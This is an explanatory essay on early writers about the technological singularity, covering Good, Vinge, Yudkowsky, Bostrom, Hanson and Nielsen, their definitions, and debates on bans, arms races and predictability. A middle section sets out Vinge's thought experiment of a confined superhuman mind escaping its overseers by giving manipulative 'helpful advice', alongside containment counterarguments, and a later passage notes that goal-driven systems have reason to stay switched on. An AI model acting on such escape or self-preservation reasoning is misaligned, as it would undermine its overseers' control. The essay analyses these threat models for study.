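# Early Singularity Writers on the Risks of the Transition to Superhuman Intelligence, and Their Critics

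## The idea of a technological singularity and who wrote about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces minds more intelligent than human beings, and the changes that follow are large enough to mark a break in history. The new minds might be computers, or people enhanced by computers or biology. The idea is older than the personal computer, but sustained debate about it began only in the 1990s, among a small number of novelists, philosophers, programmers and economists, much of it on a single email list. Many of them expected the event within decades. Most concentrated on whether humanity would survive the transition, the period from the first greater-than-human mind to a world shaped by such minds, and wrote much less about what that world would be like.

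### From von Neumann's remark to Good's machine

The term "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who did early work on game theory and computer design. After he died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote a long memorial, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a complex function does not approach any value. However close one gets to the point, the function takes values near every number, and its trend farther away does not indicate how it behaves there.

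The remark takes up one sentence, and Ulam gave no date or supporting argument for it. It concerns technology in general and does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann came closer to that subject in lectures he gave in 1949. He held that automata below a certain complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others more complex than themselves, in a process that can become "explosive". Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments.

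Irving John Good turned this into an argument about intelligence. He was a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The same page quotes his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

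Good qualified that last sentence with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". History of Information and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, both end the quotation just before these words. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, included them and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

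*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is mostly about brains and meaning. Good opened by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of such a machine, and he expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to speculate about later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument implies that machines would keep improving but not how quickly, since nothing in his definition guarantees that each machine improves on its predecessor by as much as the last one did.

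### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined von Neumann's idea of a break in history with Good's idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as its earliest example of the word in this sense. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column compared the transition to superhuman intelligence with the centre of a black hole and predicted that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

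Vinge came to the idea as a novelist. He complained in *Omni* that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible to write. To set one more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between so that the world would stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he compared his view with von Neumann's. Both thought the future would become unknowable, but von Neumann attributed this to very advanced technology, while Vinge thought it would happen because technology would create something smarter than human beings.

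He set out the idea at length in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. There Vinge made superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity"; without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He would be surprised, he added, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

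- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. If a machine can equal a human being at all, Vinge thought, more intelligent ones would follow shortly.
- A large computer network, together with the people who use it, may "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer may become so close that the user reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent.
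- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge was more confident because he saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, so if one failed, the others would remain open. But the first three all rely on better computer hardware, so the routes are less independent than they appear. He also based his dates largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous decades.

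Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing software that would make a group of people more effective than its members. The internet was moving fastest of these projects, and he suspected that it might bring on the Singularity first.

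Vinge also distinguished two ways in which a mind could exceed ours. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. For a mind that thinks a million times as fast as the people around it, to use his example, one second of outside time lasts more than eleven days, and one day lasts about 2,700 years. Strong superhumanity would be a mind better in kind, which he described only by analogy. He suggested imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence implicitly assumed the weak version, and that the strong version was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. A patient person could in principle retrace the work of a fast human-like mind step by step, but might not be able to do so for a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's.

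### The email lists, the 1998 discussion and the Singularity Institute

Vinge's idea found eager readers among the Extropians, a movement of transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Their email list opened in 1991. According to lukeprog, it hosted hundreds of discussions in which members proposed ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public.

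In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a more structured discussion of the singularity, because conversations about it rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list. The thirteen were Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Hanson also invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian and Good, but none of them commented. The discussion is therefore a good record of what interested people thought, including several sharp sceptics, but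 it does not reliably represent scientific opinion in 1998.

On the second day of the open debate, Yudkowsky, then eighteen, told the list how he had come to the subject. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) describes borrowing one of Vinge's books from a library and reaching the sentence about a world beyond our understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

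Around 2000 Yudkowsky started SL4, an email list for people already comfortable with the most extreme predictions. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how radical a future a person could contemplate without alarm. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The non-profit later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky also narrowed the word "Singularitarian". According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* entry, he meant someone who works to bring about a singularity for the good of humanity as a whole, while others apply the word to anyone who predicts one.

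The names that recur most often in the debate, besides Good and Vinge, are these:

- Yudkowsky, who had no university training, wrote about programs that could redesign themselves and, from 2001, about how to give them goals that are good for people.
- Bostrom was a philosopher at the London School of Economics when Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, proposed a branch of philosophy whose aim would be prediction. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, then made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.
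- Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, argued from long-run charts that technology improves exponentially, and brought the subject to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.
- Hanson tested claims about runaway intelligence against what economists know of growth.
- Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, classified the competing ideas and studied how technologies spread.
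- More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, accepted that superhuman minds were possible and doubted that they would remake the world overnight.
- Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, wrote *The Spike* (1997), an early popular book on the subject. Brin and Benford were also science-fiction writers, both with doctorates in physics.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power.
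- Eric Drexler worked out the idea of molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and goods atom by atom, which many of the others expected to arrive at about the same time as superintelligence.
- Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 for giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

### What the word meant

These writers used "singularity" in more than one sense. Bostrom opened his 1998 comment by separating three meanings. The first, verticality, is technological development so fast that its curve on a graph is almost vertical. The second, superintelligence, is the creation of an intellect far beyond the human one. The third, unpredictability, is a point in time beyond which people living earlier can know almost nothing.

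Sandberg had divided the ground differently, and Broderick passed his version on to the same discussion. In the transcension, human beings turn into something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by uploading, which means running a copy of a brain's workings on a computer. The prediction horizon is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on, and it nearly matches Bostrom's unpredictability. The inflexion point has no counterpart in Bostrom's list. It is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Sandberg later wrote this down as a standard growth equation, in which knowledge *X* approaches a ceiling *K*:

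*X*′(*t*) = *r*(*K* − *X*(*t*))*X*(*t*)

Growth is almost exponential while *X* is small, fastest when *X* reaches half of *K*, and close to zero as *X* approaches the ceiling, *K*. A singularity in this sense could happen without any mind smarter than ours.

Suppose that in 2045 a company switches on a machine that outdoes the best human experts at nearly every mental task. It needs the output of a power station, so only a handful exist. Factories, drug trials and courts work no faster than before, world economic growth rises from three per cent a year to four, and forecasts made in 2044 for the next twenty years turn out about as accurate as forecasts usually are. This future contains a singularity in the sense of superintelligence, but not in the sense of verticality or the prediction horizon. There is no transcension either, since people stay as they were. Whether there is an inflexion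 point depends on when growth peaks. Bostrom raised a similar case, in which superintelligence and very fast progress both came true but the future stayed predictable. He asked whether there would then have been no singularity, or one whose nature Vinge had got wrong. He regarded the question as purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. The machine of 2045 would meet only the first point. Vinge treated very fast change as a likely side effect and denied that anything would become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics to mean a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated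 description has to replace it.

By 2009 Sandberg could list nine meanings of "singularity", and philosophers had begun to use the word for Good's intelligence explosion rather than for Vinge's limit on prediction. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, notes that this use is now common. The choice of meaning affects which arguments a person can consistently use. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky sorted believers in the singularity into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and himself). The three views support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. That person is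 predicting what Vinge held to be unpredictable, and is also assuming that progress will keep to its old schedule after minds much faster than ours have taken over the work.

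## Vinge's argument that the transition could not be prevented or contained

Vinge gave a few paragraphs of his 1993 paper to whether anyone could stop the Singularity, and concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He did not set the argument out formally, but it has six steps:

1. Continued technical progress can produce superhuman intelligence.
2. Every advance in automation gives those who adopt it an economic, military or even artistic advantage over those who do not.
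3. A law or custom against such advances therefore only decides who gets them first.
4. Physical confinement of a superhuman mind is impractical.
5. Rules built into the machine, if they are strict enough to be safe, make it weaker than machines without them, and competition favours the stronger machines.
6. People can therefore neither prevent the Singularity nor contain it. They can only influence the conditions under which it begins.

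### Whether superhuman minds are possible

Although Vinge gave dates for the Singularity, he allowed that it might never happen, and cited two well-known critics of machine intelligence. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer only manipulates symbols. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed set of formal rules can prove, so the mind must do something that no computer can.

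Vinge wrote that if either Searle's or Penrose's critique was valid, there might never be a Singularity. This concedes too much to Searle. The man in Searle's Chinese room gives correct answers, and a machine that designed better weapons without understanding them would still give its owners the advantage that the rest of Vinge's argument depends on. Penrose's claim is a greater threat to the argument because it concerns limits on what machines can do. But Penrose assumes that mathematicians can know their own reasoning is consistent, which many logicians dispute.

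Hardware was another source of doubt. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop on how to build a thinking machine. By Vinge's account, the participants agreed that minds could exist outside biological tissue but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers of 1992 had at least a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people had assumed, in which case those computers might have only a ten-billionth of the brain's power. If so, Vinge thought, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but chip-makers went on fitting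 more transistors onto each chip.

Ten years later Vinge decided that he had left out the strongest argument against the Singularity. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, reprinted the paper with notes from 2003, in which he suggested that engineers might have enough raw computing power and still fail to organize it into a superhuman mind. He gave the idea a half-joking formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, *E*, grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware, *H*:

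*E* = *k* log *H*

If *H* doubles every two years, log *H* rises by the same amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware brings only linear progress in software. Vinge had admitted in 1998 that he had no measure of effectiveness to put into the formula, but he still took the possibility of linear progress in software seriously. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes a message in which he ranked the possible futures. He put a very fast transition first, and second a world with no Singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. Vinge also lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

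In 1998, Vinge named a sign that would count against this outcome. If the builders of very large systems turned to unpredictable methods modelled on biology, he wrote, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. This is roughly what happened. From about 2012, the strongest AI systems were increasingly neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. Vinge had thought people might be unable to design a mind piece by piece, and training avoids that obstacle.

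### Competition and the record of bans

Vinge thought bans would fail because no one would be willing to leave the advantages of automation to a rival. The work would go on, he argued, even if every government understood the danger and lived in "deadly fear" of it.

Vinge's argument that superhuman machines could not be contained weakens his argument that bans would fail. Suppose that two states can each build such a machine or hold back, and that the machine obeys its builder. A state that builds alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both build, each loses 2, and if both hold back, nothing changes. Each state then does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that nobody can control the machine, and that both states lose 100 if either builds it. A state gains nothing by being first, and if it understands this, it has no reason to race. Vinge's claim that confinement is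 impractical puts the world in this second situation.

Vinge's phrase "every advance in automation" suggests a reply. Each step before the last still benefits whoever takes it, and nobody knows beforehand which step will be the last. Governments may also disagree about the danger, and one optimistic government or company is enough to keep development going. These are good reasons to expect a race between rivals who are unsure of the risk, but weaker reasons to expect one in the case he described, where every government understands the threat.

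The history of arms control gives him partial support. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine have them. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had such weapons keep them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for almost two decades. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on guidelines for gene research. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* says these worked well for more than 25 years, but that a bioterrorist would not have to follow them. Many countries forbid human cloning, with apparent success, but a cloned child gives no state an advantage over its rivals.

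Bans have slowed the spread of dangerous technologies, but they have seldom led a country to give up a decisive one. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) would welcome an indefinite delay in building superhuman machines until people can guarantee that the machines are safe, but he does not think the historical record gives much reason to expect one.

Even so, the record does not show that a ban only decides who gets there first, as Vinge claimed. Nuclear controls have worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) addresses this difficulty by proposing that governments track AI chips as they track fissile material. It also describes a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage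 any rival's bid for dominance through AI. If the threat were credible, a state that broke a ban could not expect to gain dominance by doing so.

In *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Bill Joy, Brown and Duguid (2001) blamed "tunnel vision" for the belief that technology alone determines the future. They argued that people who ignore society easily come to see a single future as unavoidable. Vinge made a related point when Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. He answered that many successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not they were true.

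### Confinement and built-in rules

Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human position, but in *Engines of Creation* (1986) he argued that people could use them safely by surrounding them with rules or physical barriers and examining their results. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are a prisoner in your own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years, he argued, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Ten years of planning for you would be a little over five minutes for them. The general claim is that people cannot for long confine a mind that far out-thinks them if they also act on its advice.

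The prisoner in this story escapes by giving advice, without breaking down a wall. Drexler's plans for nanotechnology relied on walls for containment. Foresight Institute's *Safety Accidents and Abuse* describes his sealed assembler lab, a chamber in which a researcher could build any microscopic device. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a spark of static electricity can instantly burn the device up. The lab protects well against a machine that has to get through the wall, but it offers no protection if the researcher carries out the machine's suggestions.

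Thinking speed helps the prisoner less than the example implies. A master who takes one minute to read a message keeps the prisoner waiting for almost two years of subjective time, and the prisoner learns about the outside world no faster than the link allows. The masters can also limit themselves to questions with answers that are easy to check. If they ask for a mathematical proof, a simple program can verify each line without anyone trusting the author, though they have no such test for an economic plan.

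Drexler has continued to argue that superintelligent AI can be used safely. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind pursuing its goals, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He proposed instead a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, that together could do what people want from a superintelligence. In January 2025, he published an essay called "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. A collection of services contains no confined mind planning to escape, but people would have to keep choosing it over more independent machines.

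Vinge doubted that the machines' owners would choose restraint. He discussed building rules into a machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must not harm people. He called this a wonderful dream, in which a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner grants every safe wish and still has 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he expected safe rules to make a machine clearly less able, so competing owners would prefer the dangerous kind.

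Some commercial experience supports Vinge's argument. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that developers would not give agency to systems as hard to control as the language models of the time, or let them act freely on the internet. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that companies now promote AI agents. It also cites Truth Terminal, a program that ran in a loop of automatic prompts and posted to Twitter without restriction.

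Michael Nielsen, a physicist and one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, has argued for something close to the opposite of Vinge's premise. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) holds that much of the work on aligning AI with human wishes speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Nielsen argues that companies and armies want machines they can control, so the market supplies this kind of safety, which speeds up development. Where safety means obedience to the owner, the safer machine may also be the more competitive one. Vinge's premise applies better to rules that stop a machine from doing what its owner wants. If a machine refuses to help design a weapon, an owner in an arms race has a strong incentive to remove the rule.

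### What Vinge feared

Vinge thought the world after an uncontrolled Singularity could be "pretty bad". Humanity might go extinct, and he recalled Drexler's remark that governments with advanced nanotechnology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. But he doubted that extinction was the most frightening outcome.

Vinge reasoned from the different ways people treat animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as controllers inside machines or as parts of a larger intelligence. Minsky had described the mind as a society of simpler agents, and Vinge pictured a strongly superhuman mind as a society with some very competent members. Some members might only process signals, and would be more like whales than people. Others might be very human, except for a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era".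 These might be the closest thing to humanity left, which shows why he did not treat survival as enough. Vinge gave no estimate of how likely this was, and his picture depends on human-like minds being worth keeping when their makers could design something more specialized.

Vinge then turned to the Meta-Golden Rule, which he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s. Under this rule, people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Equals have an obvious reason to be kind to each other, because kindness can be returned. It is much harder to explain what a superior mind gains from being kind to one that can never return it, and Vinge reported that most of his friends did not believe in the rule. He thought that if people could follow it themselves, such kindness might be plausible in our universe. This would be weak evidence about machines, since they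 would not share the evolutionary history of human sympathy. Vinge asked readers in 1993 to help him find the rule's source, but he never found it, and the 2013 reprint still has no reference.

### Why intelligence amplification did not look safer

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would offer a safer route, because people would take part in the change. In the best future he could imagine, humans would become their own successors, their memory of their origins would temper any injustice, and those who chose not to change would be treated kindly.

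Vinge's proposals included direct links between brains and computers. He noted that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to communicate through menus, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. Adding a fast link without taking over one of the existing senses would be much harder. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around a grid of electrodes.

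By the end of the list, Vinge had given up on finding a clearly safe approach and was sure only that the proposals might give people more options. One reader of his draft had warned that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that millions of years of evolution have led people to see competition as deadly, and that an amplified person would still see it that way while holding enormous power. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. Even the most egalitarian version, in which the internet woke up together with all of humanity, could look like a nightmare.

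Vinge returned to deadly competition in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his 1998 replies. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so the losers of a contest often contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its knowledge can likewise survive elsewhere. Vinge expected superhuman minds on a network to compete more like bacteria and companies than like animals.

A more recent essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, gives a technical reason to think that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Every capacity that animals have exists because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Machine learning instead selects parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well the system performs its tasks, so training need not produce an animal's drive to preserve itself. It might still produce something similar, since language models learn from what people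 have written, and any system with a long-term goal has a reason to stay switched on.

In the discussion with Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that amplification could be slow to develop, but thought that it might then become explosive. It could also arrive unnoticed, from research that did not seem relevant.

### Nielsen's objection and Vinge's reply

These fears mostly assume that superhuman minds would take charge, an assumption Nielsen questioned in 1998. He called an AI dominant if it seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant, and limited if it leaves some of those areas to them. He argued that great intelligence does not always bring a wish to rule, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called dominant on Earth, depending on the definition. Superintelligent machines might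 similarly occupy a niche that people do not use, and would then have little incentive to dominate them. People might even harness such machines, as they have harnessed the *Penicillium* fungus. Nielsen did not predict this future, but he thought it plausible enough that AI dominance was far from certain.

Vinge accepted much of this. He wrote that bacteria really are undominated, and that people might live alongside superhuman minds and take them for a force of nature. The machines might also prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, which would allow higher data rates. However, he thought "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in the places where people live.

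The reservation is serious, because a single dominant mind on Earth would be enough to end human control, however many others had left. The comparison with bacteria is also optimistic, because bacteria are extremely numerous, adapt quickly, and live largely on things people have no use for. Chimpanzees need forests that people want for farmland and timber, and they have lost much of their habitat although few people wish them harm. Humans would be in a position more like that of chimpanzees if the machines wanted the Earth's land, energy and materials.

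In 2025, Nielsen worried less about the machines' possible goals than about the power they would give people. He argued that a deep understanding of reality leads to dangerous discoveries as well as helpful ones, even if no machine ever escapes control. Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025) quotes him as saying that many people desire to dominate others, and that this desire is "a strong inbuilt instinct". Vinge had distrusted intelligence amplification for much the same reason. An owner who wanted to rule others could use a limited AI to help them do so, even if the AI had no such goal.

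### Initial conditions

Vinge thought people could still influence the transition because they would be the ones to start it. He compared it to an avalanche, writing that even the largest starts with something small. In his view, people were free to establish the initial conditions, some of which would be less harmful than others. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear, and his belief that the later world would be largely unknowable made the choice harder.

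In his 2003 notes, Vinge added that the value of planning might depend on the speed of the takeoff. A hard takeoff of a few hundred hours would be very difficult to plan for, while a soft takeoff over decades would leave time for careful experiments. The worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states running rival "manhattan projects" for superhuman power. The last few hours might hold the equivalent of decades of spying, and both sides might surrender human judgement to some very destructive goal. He had written in 1998 that such a race could be an extinction event. Avoiding an arms race is the clearest initial condition to aim for in his writing, but rivals would have to give up an advantage, and he had argued in 1993 that they would not.

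## Whether anything can be known about the world after the transition

Vinge's hope that people could set good initial conditions conflicts with his best-known claim, that nobody living before the transition can know what comes after it. He put the claim most strongly in a *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), where he said that machines smarter than any human would end the human era, and that he called this a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

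The claim goes beyond ordinary uncertainty about the future. As Bostrom pointed out in 1998, it means that knowledge of the later world cannot be had at all, however hard people work to get it. It also combines three ideas that are easy to confuse:

- Nobody before the transition can predict what will happen after it.
- No human being can understand how superhuman minds think, even with such minds available to study.
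- No human being can imagine what it is like to be such a mind, or to live in its world.

People might be unable to predict events after the transition, to follow a superhuman mind's reasoning, or to know what its experience is like, and any of these could be true without the others. A beginner playing chess against a strong computer cannot predict its moves or follow the reasons for them, but can predict that it will win. A biologist can explain how a bat's sonar works and predict where the bat will fly without knowing what it is like to perceive by echo. Most arguments for unknowability concern minds and experience, but its practical importance depends mainly on whether people can predict events.

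### The arguments for unknowability

Vinge began with a difficulty for novelists that he had described in *Omni*. He wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". This is good evidence about what novelists can write, but a novel needs much more than a forecast does. An author might be sure that a superintelligence would surround the Sun with solar panels and still have no characters or plot.

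Vinge's main argument was an analogy with animals. When asked to imagine the world a month or two after the Singularity, he could point only to the rise of humankind among the other species. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. Reason magazine quotes him as comparing people's present view of events after the Singularity to a flatworm's view of opera. The analogies imply that every kind of mind, including the human mind, has a limit to what it can grasp.

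Vinge had another reason, which does not depend on animals. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy, merge, enlarge or shrink parts of themselves to suit a problem. Many human concepts depend on minds being separate and lasting. If a mind divided into forty copies in the morning, and thirty-nine of them merged again in the evening while the last was erased, human law and morality would not settle whether anyone had died. Vinge concluded that the later era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil". His argument shows that some present concepts may fail, but to make it he had to describe the later world in some detail.

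Yudkowsky (1996) took the claim further. His email *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* announced a web essay, "Staring Into The Singularity", meant to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. The essay also explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and it offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

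Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a fuller defence in *Singularity Analysis*, describing two barriers to understanding. The complexity barrier concerns thoughts too intricate for a human brain, and the simplicity barrier concerns the loss of everything that people take for granted. Most of human life, he argued, results from how history happened to go. Our expectations rest on evolution, the physics of everyday objects, and game theory, the study of how agents act when the result depends on one another's choices.

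People usually alter what already exists because starting again takes too much work. A superintelligence could start again, which Yudkowsky compared to a programmer having a major insight and throwing away an entire program. He therefore proposed testing any argument about the later world by whether it could be explained to an AI that has no human assumptions. "People will still want to get married" fails this test, while "Any machine that does work will need a source of energy" passes. The test is useful, but it doesn't rule out every prediction. Game theory may also pass, since its theorems apply to any agents with conflicting aims. Yudkowsky took this into account and asked whether there would be conflicting aims, limited resources or even separate agents.

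### Whether people can predict events

Bostrom's objection was practical. If nobody can know anything about the later world, nobody has a reason to try to make the transition go well. The standard formula for the expected value of an act *A* makes this precise:

*EV*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *A*) × *V*(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible later world, *P*(*w* | *A*) is the probability of that world if someone does *A*, and *V*(*w*) is how good it would be. If people have no idea how their acts affect the later world, they must use the same probabilities for every act. All acts, including careful preparation and recklessness, then have the same expected value.

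The objection shows that nobody can consistently believe the later world is completely unpredictable and also urge people to steer, as Vinge did, or to hurry, as Yudkowsky did. The later world could still be unknowable, however inconvenient that would be. The formula also shows that steering requires very little knowledge. If one way of building the first superintelligence gives humanity a 30 per cent chance of survival and another gives 31 per cent, the difference is worth a great deal of effort, even if nobody can say anything else about the world that follows.

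Sandberg and Hanson were more troubled by the claim's effect on discussion. Sandberg complained that many conversations ended when someone announced that nobody could predict anything after the Singularity, much as believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". He thought this also made people feel helpless before what they took to be destiny. Hanson agreed that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many capable people. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans who scolded others for analysing the world after the Singularity.

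Hanson had met this attitude on the Extropians list a few weeks before. In *Re: The Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he replied to a member who doubted that anyone "who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about a superintelligence, and was not sure that even Darwin's principles would still hold. Hanson asked what would count as sensible speculation. The member did want models of the period before superintelligence, so that people could adjust their course as they approached it, and objected only to forecasting "too far too soon".

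Nielsen argued that to predict is to give different probabilities to different futures. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, for example, but the evidence made it very likely. By this definition, a future is unpredictable only if people have no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than any other. Nielsen found it ridiculous to say this of a world with superhuman machines, even if predictions about it would be much less reliable than predictions about ours.

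He proposed to start by ruling out impossible futures. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody can do either. So if a superintelligence appears on Earth in 2045, nothing it does will affect the nearest star, a little over four light years away, before 2049. In 1982 two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without new physics or knowing what the technology will be.

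Computer scientists have proved limits of the same kind. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, the task is to work out the output of a logic circuit from a short description, and the circuit may be exponentially larger than the description. No ordinary algorithm can do this efficiently in every case, whether a person or a superintelligence writes it.

Vinge recalled having once suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. But physical limits such as relativity don't settle the most pressing questions, such as whether people will flourish or go extinct, because they hold in either case. Nielsen admitted that he was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions after the Singularity,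 which are already hard to forecast today.

Bostrom went further, predicting that a superintelligence would start colonizing space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This is plausible because extra matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. It conflicts with Vinge's suggestion to Kelly about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations, that they might have become too weird for us to interact with. If Bostrom was right, a weird civilization would still spread, and we would probably notice. By 1998 Vinge thought that self-destruction would explain the silence better than a singularity would. He was therefore weighing a hypothesis about superhuman civilizations against evidence, which would be pointless if nothing could be known about them.

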